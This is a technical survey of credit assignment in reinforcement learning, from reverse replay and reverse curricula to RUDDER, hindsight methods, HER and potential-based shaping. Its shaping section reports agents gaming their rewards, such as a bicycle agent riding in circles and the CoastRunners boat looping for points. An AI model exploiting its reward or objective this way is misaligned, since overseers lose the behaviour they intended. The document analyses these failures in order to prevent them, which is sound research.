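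Animals also seem to replay experience in a useful order. In the rat hippocampus, *place cells* fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Foster and Wilson recorded these cells in rats that had just run along a track (*Reverse replay of behavioural sequences in hippocampal place cells during the awake state*, 2006). When the rats paused, the cells fired again in reverse order and much faster than during the run. Mattar and Daw explain such sequences with a rule similar to prioritised sweeping (*Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, 2018). The priority of a remembered step is its *gain* (how much more reward the animal would get from a better choice there) times its *need* (how often it expects to be in that state in the near future). After an unexpected reward, the gain is highest one step before the reward, then two steps before it, which produces a reverse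 sequence.

### Reverse updates in deep networks

Lee and colleagues' Episodic Backward Update applies reverse updates to DQN. The agent samples a whole episode instead of single transitions and calculates the targets from the episode's last step to its first.

Updating backwards through an episode can make overestimation worse unless the method is changed further. Q-learning's maximum is biased upward, and a reverse pass takes a new maximum at every step, carrying the bias through the whole episode at once. Errors in neighbouring states also tend to be similar. Consecutive Atari frames may differ by only a few pixels, so a network that overestimates the value of one frame probably overestimates the next.

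The remedy is a *diffusion factor* β between 0 and 1. Let s′ be the next state, a′ the action the agent took there, and y′ the target already calculated for that action. The algorithm mixes y′ with the network's existing estimate before it takes the maximum:

Q̃(s′, a′) ← β y′ + (1 − β) Q̃(s′, a′)

y = r + γ maxₐ Q̃(s′, a)

With β = 1, this is a plain reverse update, and with β = 0, it is ordinary one-step Q-learning. Suppose the last target is too high by 1, γ is 0.99, and the actions the agent took have the highest estimates throughout. Each step back multiplies the error by βγ. After ten steps back, the error is 0.904 if β = 1, but less than 0.001 if β = 0.5.

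The factor weakens correct information just as much. In the corridor, with β = 0.5, the target for S0 after the first straight run is 0.041 instead of 0.6561. That is still better than zero, and later episodes can build on it. Caution is also needed in random environments, where a bad action may lead to a reward by luck. Lee and colleagues prove that the estimates still converge in such environments if β is small enough.

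Their experiments support this account of the errors. In mazes where each position appeared as a pair of images of handwritten digits, neighbouring states looked unrelated and β = 1 worked best. In most Atari games it did worse than β = 0.5, and in the two games they examined closely, its estimates were far above the actual returns. Across 49 games, with scores scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player 100%, the results were:

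| Method | Frames of play | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 million | 134% | 40% |
| Prioritised replay | 10 million | 157% | 41% |
| Backward update, β = 0.5 | 10 million | 254% | 52% |
| Backward update, adaptive β | 20 million | 348% | 93% |
| DQN | 200 million | 241% | 94% |

The adaptive version trains eleven networks with different values of β and regularly copies the most successful one. In the game Breakout, β started near 1, when rewards were rare, and later settled near 0.5. Very high scores in a few games raise the mean, so the median is more reliable here. By median score, the adaptive version matched DQN's final result with about a tenth of the experience.

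### Imagining steps back from the goal

The methods so far can only work backwards from a reward the agent has already received. In *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Edwards and colleagues instead give the agent a goal state and a reward function that it can apply to imagined states. A neural network, the *backward model*, takes a state and the action that led to it, and predicts how that action changed the state. Subtracting the predicted change from the state gives the previous state.

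The backward model learns from the agent's real steps. Meanwhile, the agent repeatedly starts from an imagined visit to the goal, picks an action, calculates the previous state, and continues from there for five or ten steps. It adds these imagined transitions to its replay memory, and a double Q-learning version of DQN trains on both real and imagined transitions.

Edwards and colleagues tested this on square grids with sides of 5 to 20 cells, where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. The method's advantage over the same algorithm without imagined steps grew with grid size. It also did better on the three-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle, although its performance there deteriorated, possibly because of overfitting. These are small problems, and a grid is an easy case because a move has the same effect almost everywhere.

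The backward model learns from steps near the start but has to predict what happens near the goal, so it is least reliable where its predictions would be most useful. In a maze, it may predict paths through walls the agent has never seen. The resulting values draw the agent towards the goal until it hits a wall. The model then learns about the wall, and the values change. This error corrects itself because it sends the agent to the place where the prediction is wrong. If the model missed a real path, it would not be corrected in this way and would give no help there.

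Even with a perfect model, some steps have more than one possible previous state. If an agent in S0 of the corridor has just moved left, it may have come from S1 or already been in S0. Edwards and colleagues handle this in the Hanoi puzzle by predicting probabilities instead of a single change.

Copying backward experience directly can also be harmful. *Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021) trains a second agent to work backwards from the solution of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. An agent that learns near the solution may simply learn to bring every box closer to a target, so the method turns the backward agent's paths into hints instead of having the forward agent imitate its moves in reverse. The forward agent learns which hints are useful.

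### Starting practice near the goal

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down ladders, swing from a rope and jump over a skull to reach the first key. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Episodic Backward Update scored zero because it had no reward to pass back to earlier steps.

A *reverse curriculum* avoids this search by starting each attempt close to the goal. In the return-to-start corridor with twenty moves, random play needs an average of 2,097,150 steps to succeed once. Suppose instead that the agent can start anywhere, an attempt ends at the first mistake, and one success is enough to learn a move. From the last state before the goal, the agent fails once on average before it succeeds. It then starts one state further back, where only the first move is new. Learning the new move with k moves to go takes an average of 1 + k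 steps, so learning all twenty takes an average of 230 steps. The total grows with the square of the corridor's length instead of exponentially.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the idea to an early method called "learning from easy missions". Florensa, Held and colleagues automated it for simulated robots in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their algorithm begins with a single goal state and takes short random walks from it to find nearby starting points. After each round of training, it keeps the starts from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time and takes new random walks from those. It also mixes in some older starts so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach the goal from them.

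The method requires the trainer to know a goal state and be able to reset the agent to any state. Random actions must also be able to lead from the starting states to the goal and back. An egg-breaking task would not meet the last requirement, because no sequence of actions leads from a broken egg to a whole one.

A robot arm had to place a ring over a tight-fitting peg in one task and insert and turn a key in another. When trained from starts spread evenly over the whole task, the arm succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, almost always from positions next to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. The curriculum doesn't alter the reward, so a policy that is best from every training start is also best for the original task, provided the training starts cover the same states.

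A demonstration removes the need for reversible actions, because it supplies a path from the start to the goal. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one game with a score of 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Their agent began near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstration's score from that point, the starting point moved slightly earlier. The agent learned to maximise the game's score rather than copy the player. It eventually scored 74,500 from the beginning, partly by collecting more diamonds and by using a key that, unknown to Salimans and Chen, reappears after a while.

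The agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% at each frame. These repeats take the agent away from the states it practised in. Training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistently the method works. They also failed to find settings that worked for the full games of Gravitar and Pitfall.

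### Starting language models from partial solutions

A language model is unusually easy to reset because its state is just the question and the text so far. A trainer can supply the first part of a correct solution, let the model finish it, and reward only the final answer. *QuestA* (2025) includes a calculation of how many attempts this can save. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, 10/q attempts produce at least one success with probability above 99%. A partial solution that raises q from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore reduces the number of attempts from ten million to a thousand.

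Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, calling their method R3. They cut each solution at about five or six points and trained Llama2-7B on eight reasoning tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an average accuracy of 61.5%. Moving the start back in stages raised this only to 62.8%, with sharp drops whenever the stage changed. Mixing all the starting points throughout training gave 65.6%, so most of the gain came from the variety of starts rather than their order.

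Order seems to matter more when complete solutions are very hard to find. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaBack, which adjusts how much of the solution the model sees separately for each problem, showing less after the model does well and more after it does badly. In one artificial task, the model had to produce a chain of 16 linked answers, which random guessing gets right once in 65,536 attempts. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 training iterations. With R3, it reached a reward of only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 iterations, and with ordinary reinforcement learning it stayed at 0.1, the reward for correct formatting alone.

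The differences on real mathematics problems were smaller. With a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, R3 scored slightly higher on the easy GSM8K problems (41.5% against 39.2%) but lower on the harder DeepScaleR set (6.6% against 9.0%). AdaBack gave no benefit when the model could soon solve almost every training problem without hints.

Several methods from 2026 control difficulty by changing the length of the supplied part, or *prefix*. Many of them build on GRPO, a common training method that makes several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts, this happens 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%, but less than 1% of the time when it is 50%.

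*POPE* (2026) takes its prefixes from solutions by humans or other reliable sources, while *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) introduces PrefixRL, which takes them from successful attempts in earlier runs. PrefixRL reached the same training reward twice as fast as the strongest alternative, even counting the compute used to collect those attempts, and its final reward was three times higher.

A prefix that is useful at first makes the problem too easy as the model improves. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) therefore adjusts prefix lengths during training to keep the average success rate near 50%, then shrinks them to zero over the last fifth of training. He compared several methods on hard mathematics problems, using the same model (Qwen3-1.7B) and amount of computation. After training, he tested the models on new problems without a prefix.

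| Training method | Correct on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO without prefixes | 30.1% |
| Fixed prefixes (PrefixRL) | 36.2% |
| Prefixes shortened on a fixed schedule | 36.8% |
| Prefixes adjusted to 50% success | 48.2% |

Smaller models gained more. Accuracy was 22.2 points higher than with GRPO alone for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 9.2 points higher for one with 4 billion. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to choose the first prefix lengths, and Beliaev has not released the training code. All these methods also need a correct solution for each training problem and a reliable way to check answers.

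Finishing a solution is not the same skill as starting one. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) makes the difference explicit by splitting the log-probability of a whole solution into two terms:

log π(prefix and continuation | question) = log π(prefix | question) + log π(continuation | question, prefix)

Training only on the continuation directly improves only the last term. The model may also become more likely to write a good opening, since openings and continuations use the same network and many of the same skills, but this isn't guaranteed. Beliaev's results suggest that much of the skill carries over. Even when he never phased out the prefixes, the model reached 44.8% accuracy without them. After the full training, it solved about 17% of the training problems on which all 16 of its original attempts had failed.

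The model's own first steps may also lead to situations that no reference solution contains. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, therefore adds a second stage of training. After the starting point has moved back along the reference solutions, the agent practises from points it has reached in its own attempts, first near the beginning of the task and then further into it.

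## Moving a late reward to the steps that earned it

With TD learning, credit for picking up a key has to pass back through every state between the key and the door it opens. Some methods skip those states by identifying which steps in a completed episode mattered and crediting them directly.

### Paying each step for a change in the predicted return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019), in *RUDDER*, turn credit assignment into a prediction problem. Their method works as follows:

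1. A neural network reads completed episodes step by step. After every step, it predicts the total reward of the whole episode.
2. Each step receives a new reward, equal to the prediction after that step minus the prediction before it. The first step receives the whole of the first prediction.
3. A correction at the end pays out the difference between the actual return and the last prediction.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns from the new rewards instead of the original ones.

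If fₜ is the prediction after step t, T is the last step and G is the actual return, the new rewards add up to

f₀ + (f₁ − f₀) + … + (f_T − f_T₋₁) + (G − f_T) = G

Every prediction is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The total is right even if the predictions are poor. Each policy therefore keeps the same expected return, so the best policies don't change.

Suppose an agent enters a room and picks up a key half the time. It then walks for 60 uneventful steps to a door, which it tries to open 80% of the time. The door opens only with the key, and opening it earns a reward of 10. A perfect predictor of the reward would start at 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, then move to 8 if the agent takes the key and to 0 if it doesn't.

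| Step | Takes key, opens door | Takes key, ignores door | Leaves key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the room | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Takes or leaves the key | +4 | +4 | −4 |
| Walks 60 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries or ignores the door | +2 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Once the agent has the key, its later rewards average 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. The average is zero whenever the predictions are exact, because an exact prediction already includes everything the agent can expect, so later changes in it must average zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that expected future rewards are zero if and only if the average new reward at each step is the difference between successive action values, Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

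The agent can then evaluate an action by its immediate reward alone. The reward is 4 for taking the key and −4 for leaving it. The agent observes the difference of 8, which is the true difference in value, without noise. With the original reward, the return after taking the key is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 4, and unrelated rewards along the way would add more noise.

These rewards are right for only one policy. If the agent learns to take the key every time, the prediction on entering the room rises to 8, so the reward for taking the key becomes 0 and the reward for leaving it becomes −8. The network therefore needs further training as the policy improves.

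The guarantee also assumes that γ = 1. If the agent discounts the new rewards with γ = 0.99, then in an episode where it takes the key and ignores the door, the two early rewards of 4 hardly shrink, but the loss of 8 comes 62 steps after the first reward and shrinks to 4.3. The discounted return is about 3.7, although the agent has achieved nothing.

### Why the predictor needs a memory

A network that receives only the current state and action must predict the return from scratch at every step. Its errors vary from one step to the next, and these variations become false rewards. RUDDER uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step. If it overestimates the return by 1 both before and after a step, the error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

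The network could also predict the return from the final state alone, because that state shows whether the agent is holding the key. The early step where the agent picked it up would then get no credit. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between successive states and actions, so it has to detect the pickup when it happens and store that information. RUDDER also keeps episodes with surprising returns in a separate memory, the *lessons buffer*, and replays them more often.

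A predictor fitted to a few successes will pick up patterns that are due to chance. Suppose each of the 60 steps to the door involves an irrelevant choice between left and right. After three successes, each choice has a one in four chance of having gone the same way every time, so about 15 of the 60 will look as if success depended on them. After ten successes, the expected number is only 0.12. The final correction still preserves the episode's total, but false rewards before it slow learning and mislead an agent that relies on immediate rewards alone. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER, starts training the LSTM only after collecting more than 256 episodes with at least two different returns.

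### How much RUDDER helped

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two matter. Going up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately. In another, the agent must approach a bomb to defuse it, although every step towards it brings a small penalty. The third task has a single important choice, followed by many random events that also affect the final reward. In all three tasks, RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than every other method tested to reach 90% of the best possible return, with 100 runs per setting. The other methods included TD learning with eligibility traces, Monte Carlo learning and, in the first task, potential-based shaping, which adds rewards for progress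 without changing the best policy.

The Atari results were more mixed. The researchers added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, and trained both versions on 52 games for 200 million frames each. RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and PPO alone in 20. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO in 23, a split that could easily be chance. The gains were much larger in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards:

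| Game | Delay in frames | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

These scores average only three training runs per game. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a method for moving late rewards helps little when rewards come promptly. Training the LSTM also takes extra time, and the LSTM handles very long episodes poorly.

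Pignatelli and colleagues find that redistribution methods consistently improve on their TD baselines in experiments, but note that the methods have no formal guarantee of doing so.

### Is TD learning exponentially slow?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also claim that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. The proof in the preprint, *RUDDER* (2018), assumes that all estimates start at zero, the only reward comes at the end, and the step size α is below 1. A state that is i steps before the end gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and that update is the reward times αⁱ⁺¹. With α = 0.1 and a delay of ten steps, the first update is a hundred-billionth of the reward. With eligibility traces, the effect of the reward also shrinks exponentially with the delay, unless γ and λ are both 1.

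A tiny first update does not by itself make learning exponentially slow, because later updates are larger. In the corridor with five moves and α = 0.1, the estimate for S0 took 47 episodes to get halfway to its correct value. With 50 moves it would take about 497, roughly ten times as many. Each episode is also ten times longer, so the number of steps grows by a factor of about 106, slightly more than the 100 that quadratic growth would give. The preprint likewise describes TD learning as "superquadratic" when the agent always follows the same path and the step size is fixed.

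The exponential claim applies to agents whose paths vary because of chance or exploration. Such an agent may rarely revisit a state, so each state gets few updates. The preprint also cites an earlier proof that Q-learning is exponentially slow when its step size falls as 1/i, where i is the number of the update. Long delays therefore slow TD learning, but how much depends on the step size and on how often the agent revisits the same states.

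### Other ways to divide the return

Later methods divide up the return with simpler models, and *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. One learns a reward for each state and action, and fits the sum of these rewards to the episode's return. Another uses only a random sample of the episode's steps for this fit, which takes less computation. The simplest, IRCR, gives every step an equal share of the return.

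Splitting the reward equally still gives the agent some information about which steps mattered. In the key example, each of the 63 steps in a successful episode would get 10/63 = 0.159. Averaged over all episodes, taking the key would earn 0.127 and leaving it would earn 0, while an irrelevant step would earn 0.063 whichever way the agent moved. The agent needs many episodes to detect this difference.

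Researchers have also applied this idea to language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes the reward for a final answer over segments of a model's reasoning, and uses known reference answers to estimate how the expected reward changes. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) redistributes the final reward over the turns of a conversation. The last turn receives the final reward minus the credit given to earlier turns, so the total stays the same. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to events that help explain the outcome, also without changing the total.

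### Linking an early state to a distant reward

RUDDER explains the return of a whole episode. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, instead explain each reward separately, using the states that came before it. Their agent remembers every state in the episode so far and learns to predict the present reward as

r̂ₜ = g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)] + b(sₜ)

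Here c(s) is the contribution of an earlier state, b(sₜ) is that of the present state, and the gate g(sₜ), between 0 and 1, controls whether the earlier states matter now. In the key example, the gate should open at the door, and c should be large for the state in which the agent has just taken the key. The agent can use c as soon as it reaches that state in a new episode. It learns from a weighted sum of the ordinary reward and c(sₜ), which is called the *synthetic return*.

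Raposo and colleagues tested the method on a task where the agent has 15 steps to pick up a key, then 60 steps to collect apples worth 1 each, which serve as a distraction, and then up to 10 steps to open a door worth 5. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, learned to collect the apples but not to take the key consistently. With synthetic returns, it learned both, and c rose sharply when the agent took the key.

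In a ball-catching game where all 20 results came only at the end, the agent with synthetic returns caught every ball after 60 million steps. The agent without them averaged 13 catches after 200 million steps. In the Atari game Skiing, which penalises missed gates only at the end, the best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps. Agent57, the previous record holder, had needed 43.5 billion. But other runs did much worse, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

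Unlike RUDDER, this method changes an episode's total reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It can also credit a state that is correlated with the reward but doesn't cause it. Suppose the agent nearly always passes a statue on its way to the key. Passing the statue and taking the key then predict the door's reward about equally well, and the regression may credit either. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing determines which state gets the credit when several predict the same reward. If the statue gets it, the agent may learn to visit the statue and skip the key. Failing to get the door's reward would eventually correct the estimate, but only if the agent keeps trying both.

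### Asking which actions the outcome makes more likely

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare two probabilities. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a before the outcome is known. The *hindsight distribution* h(a | s, y) gives the probability that the agent took a, given that it later reached state y. By Bayes' rule, their ratio measures how much the action changed the chance of reaching y:

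h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(reach y | s, a) / P(reach y | s)

In the key example, the agent takes the key with probability 0.5, but it must have taken it in every episode where the door opened. The ratio is therefore 1/0.5 = 2 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. An irrelevant move on the way to the door is as likely in those episodes as in any other, so its ratio is 1.

Multiplying each later reward by this ratio gives the value of every action:

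Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of [γ (h₁/π) r₁ + γ² (h₂/π) r₂ + …]

The rewards r₁, r₂, … come one, two and more steps later, and h₁, h₂, … are the hindsight probabilities of action a, given the states where those rewards occur. The average is over all episodes from s, whichever action the agent took. With γ = 1, the average return of 4 becomes 4 × 2 = 8 for taking the key and 4 × 0 = 0 for leaving it, which are the correct values. A single success therefore provides evidence about both actions, whereas a Monte Carlo learner would update only the value of the action it took.

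A second version uses the episode's return G in place of a later state. It estimates the advantage of an action by averaging

[1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)] × G

over episodes in which the agent took that action. For taking the key, this is (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5 in a successful episode and 0 in a failed one. The average is 0.8 × 5 = 4, the correct advantage. But the formula requires every possible return to remain possible after the action. Leaving the key rules out a return of 10, so the formula gives 0 for that action instead of −4.

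Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small problems, with 100 runs each. In a chain where every state had a shortcut to the goal, the version that used later states learned to take the shortcut faster than an ordinary actor-critic agent. That version was also the most robust to random intermediate rewards in a task where only the first choice mattered and the states that followed looked alike. The version that used returns did no better than the ordinary agent in that task, because it had to model the random rewards. It had the advantage in a third task, where the agent couldn't see which state its action had led to.

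Learning h is difficult. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still lists learning it efficiently from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) is an attempt to make the ratio more stable. Small errors in h can matter a great deal in the second version because h is in the denominator. If an irrelevant action has a probability of 0.5 but the model puts its hindsight probability at 0.01, the factor in brackets is −49 instead of 0, and a successful episode would count heavily against that action.

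Language models can remove the need to train a separate model for h. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces HCAPO, which shows the agent's own model the outcome and uses it to estimate how likely each past action was given that outcome. *TreeHCA* (2026) points out that HCAPO rescales and clips the resulting scores, so they are no longer the exact ratios in the theorem. *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids the extra pass through the model by using Bayes' rule again, dividing the probability of success after an action by the probability before it. In the key example this is 0.8/0.4 = 2, the same as before. RUDDER would use the difference between these two probabilities, so both methods depend on accurate estimates of the chance of success.

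Hindsight can also separate skill from luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) looks for later events that affect the return but don't depend on the action, such as the number of apples in the next room. Subtracting their influence gives a less noisy estimate of the action's effect.

### Treating a failure as success at another goal

All these methods need some variation in the reward, so they can do little before the first success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by training an agent to reach many different goals. When an attempt misses its goal, the agent can still learn from it how to reach the place where it ended up.

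The method, known as HER, gives the policy and the value estimates the goal as an extra input. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent chooses a goal g and acts for one episode, trying to reach it.
2. It stores every transition with the goal g and the corresponding reward, usually −1 until it reaches the goal.
3. It picks other goals that it did reach in the episode, recalculates the reward for each and stores more copies of the transitions with these goals.
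4. It trains on a random sample of all the stored transitions, using an off-policy method such as DQN.

Suppose an agent in a long corridor aims for state 20 but ends in state 3. Every reward is −1 under the original goal, but the same moves count as a success if the goal is relabelled as state 3. This relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. As the agent improves, it reaches more distant states, so the relabelled goals become harder without anyone designing a curriculum.

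Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and the agent must match a target pattern. DQN alone solved it only up to n = 13, which gives 8,192 possible patterns. DQN with HER easily solved it at n = 50, which gives more than 10¹⁵ patterns. The agent can match a pattern it has never produced because the network generalises from one target to another.

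They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. Without HER, the algorithm failed at all three tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, the algorithm solved all three almost perfectly. The best goals for relabelling were four or eight states chosen at random from later in the same episode. No other choice came close to solving the sliding task. HER also helped when the researchers cared about only one goal, although training on many goals was faster.

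For the pick-and-place task, the researchers started half the training episodes with the robot already holding the box. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. On a real robot, the policy at first succeeded in two of five attempts. After retraining with small random errors in the box's position, it succeeded in all five.

### Lucky outcomes and goals that don't transfer

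HER works less well when outcomes depend on chance. Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that HER is unbiased if every action has a fixed result and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Their counterexample adds an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabelling makes every such jump look like a successful way to reach the state where the agent landed.

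The error can be large. With 100 states, a jump reaches a particular goal 1% of the time, but if the agent stores four relabelled copies for every original, about 80% of the stored jumps for that goal are successes. HER learns to choose the jump every time, both in theory and in Blier and Ollivier's experiments.

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes this as survivorship bias. If an accident stops a robot before it reaches a place, relabelling never uses that place as the goal of the failed attempt, so the stored data understate the risk. In the paper's grid example, a short route crosses an area with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. HER learns to take it instead of a longer, safe route, and succeeds less often than ordinary Q-learning. The paper's correction estimates how likely each relabelled goal was and weights the update accordingly. It counteracted the bias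 without losing HER's efficiency, although large weights made learning noisy. Limiting the weights gave the best results but brought back a little of the bias.

Relabelling also requires goals that the agent can identify from what happened. If a robot puts a box in the wrong place, that place can serve as the new goal. But a lost chess game doesn't achieve another useful goal, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem rarely solves a different one. Even a valid new goal may leave out the important step. An agent that reaches the locked door without the key learns how to walk to the door but not that it needs the key.

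Language makes more failures usable because a model can describe what an agent did achieve. *AgentHER* (2026) writes new instructions for failed runs of language-model agents. It accepts an instruction only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two separate model judges are confident that the run fulfils it. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), about half the failed runs counted as successes after relabelling. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels the failures of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, while they train on a task they can't yet solve. When a judge replaces an exact test, however, the agent may also learn from runs that only appear to fulfil the new instruction.

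## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who knows what progress towards the goal looks like can reward that progress directly instead of relabelling failures. Psychologists call this *shaping*. To train a rat to push a lever, B. F. Skinner first had to reward any movement towards it. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the sum of the task reward R and the shaping reward F, but the best policy under that sum may not be the best policy for the task.

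### Progress rewards that pay for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It received a reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and no penalty on the other half. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

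OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in the racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points by hitting targets along the course. An agent that learned from this score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

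DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But according to OpenAI, the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, so the targets were a substitute for the task reward as well as a guide towards it. Fixing the shaping would not have been enough without also rewarding the agent for finishing the race.

The corridor from the first section shows how large a progress reward has to be to cause this failure. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of b for every move right and nothing for a move left, in addition to the reward of 1 for reaching S5. In S4 it can finish and collect 1 + b. It can also step left to S3, step right again for another b, and repeat this forever, which is worth

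0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) = 0.9b / 0.19 ≈ 4.74b

This exceeds 1 + b when b is above about 0.268, and the best policy then never finishes. A higher discount factor lets a smaller bonus have the same effect. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.021 is enough.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the failure on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They added a reward of 1 for every move right or down and trained the agent for 100 episodes in each of 50 runs. The agent's performance got worse over time as it learned to collect the bonuses in a loop. The same kind of bonus did less harm when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, because the aim there is to keep the episode going as long as possible.

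### Charging for lost progress

The corridor bonus fails because the agent keeps its payment for moving right even after it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a general way of taking the payment back. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

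F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards add the following to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to the potential of every later state, so after N steps the sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change that because it doesn't choose where it starts.

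The argument works from any state, so for every policy

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where V′ and Q′ are the values under R + F. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their advantages stay the same. The best policies are therefore the same with and without the shaping reward, which is the property called *policy invariance*. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies are also preserved: a policy that is 0.01 short of the best under R + F is 0.01 short under R. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace this half of the theorem back to work by Porteus in 1975.

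In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare the potential to potential energy in physics. The energy a hiker needs to overcome gravity depends on the heights of the start and the end, not on the path between them. The comparison is exact only without discounting.

The factor γ in the formula is easy to overlook, and Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, mentions that practitioners sometimes leave it out. The reward is then

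Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets doesn't change the best policy, but the last term rewards the agent every time it arrives in a state with a high potential, including repeated arrivals in the same state. If γ is close to 1, each reward is small, but over a long stay the rewards can add up to nearly the whole potential.

### What the theorem says about other shaping rewards

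Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F is not potential-based, then for some choice of transition probabilities and task reward R, with the same states and actions, no best policy under R + F is best under R.

To see why, suppose there are two routes from the same state, and F adds 0.3 more to the first route's return than to the second's. If a task makes the agent choose between them and the second earns 0.1 more in task reward, the second is best for the task, but the first is ahead by 0.2 under R + F. A designer can rule out such cases without knowing the task only if F adds the same amount to every route from a given state, which leads back to the potential-based form.

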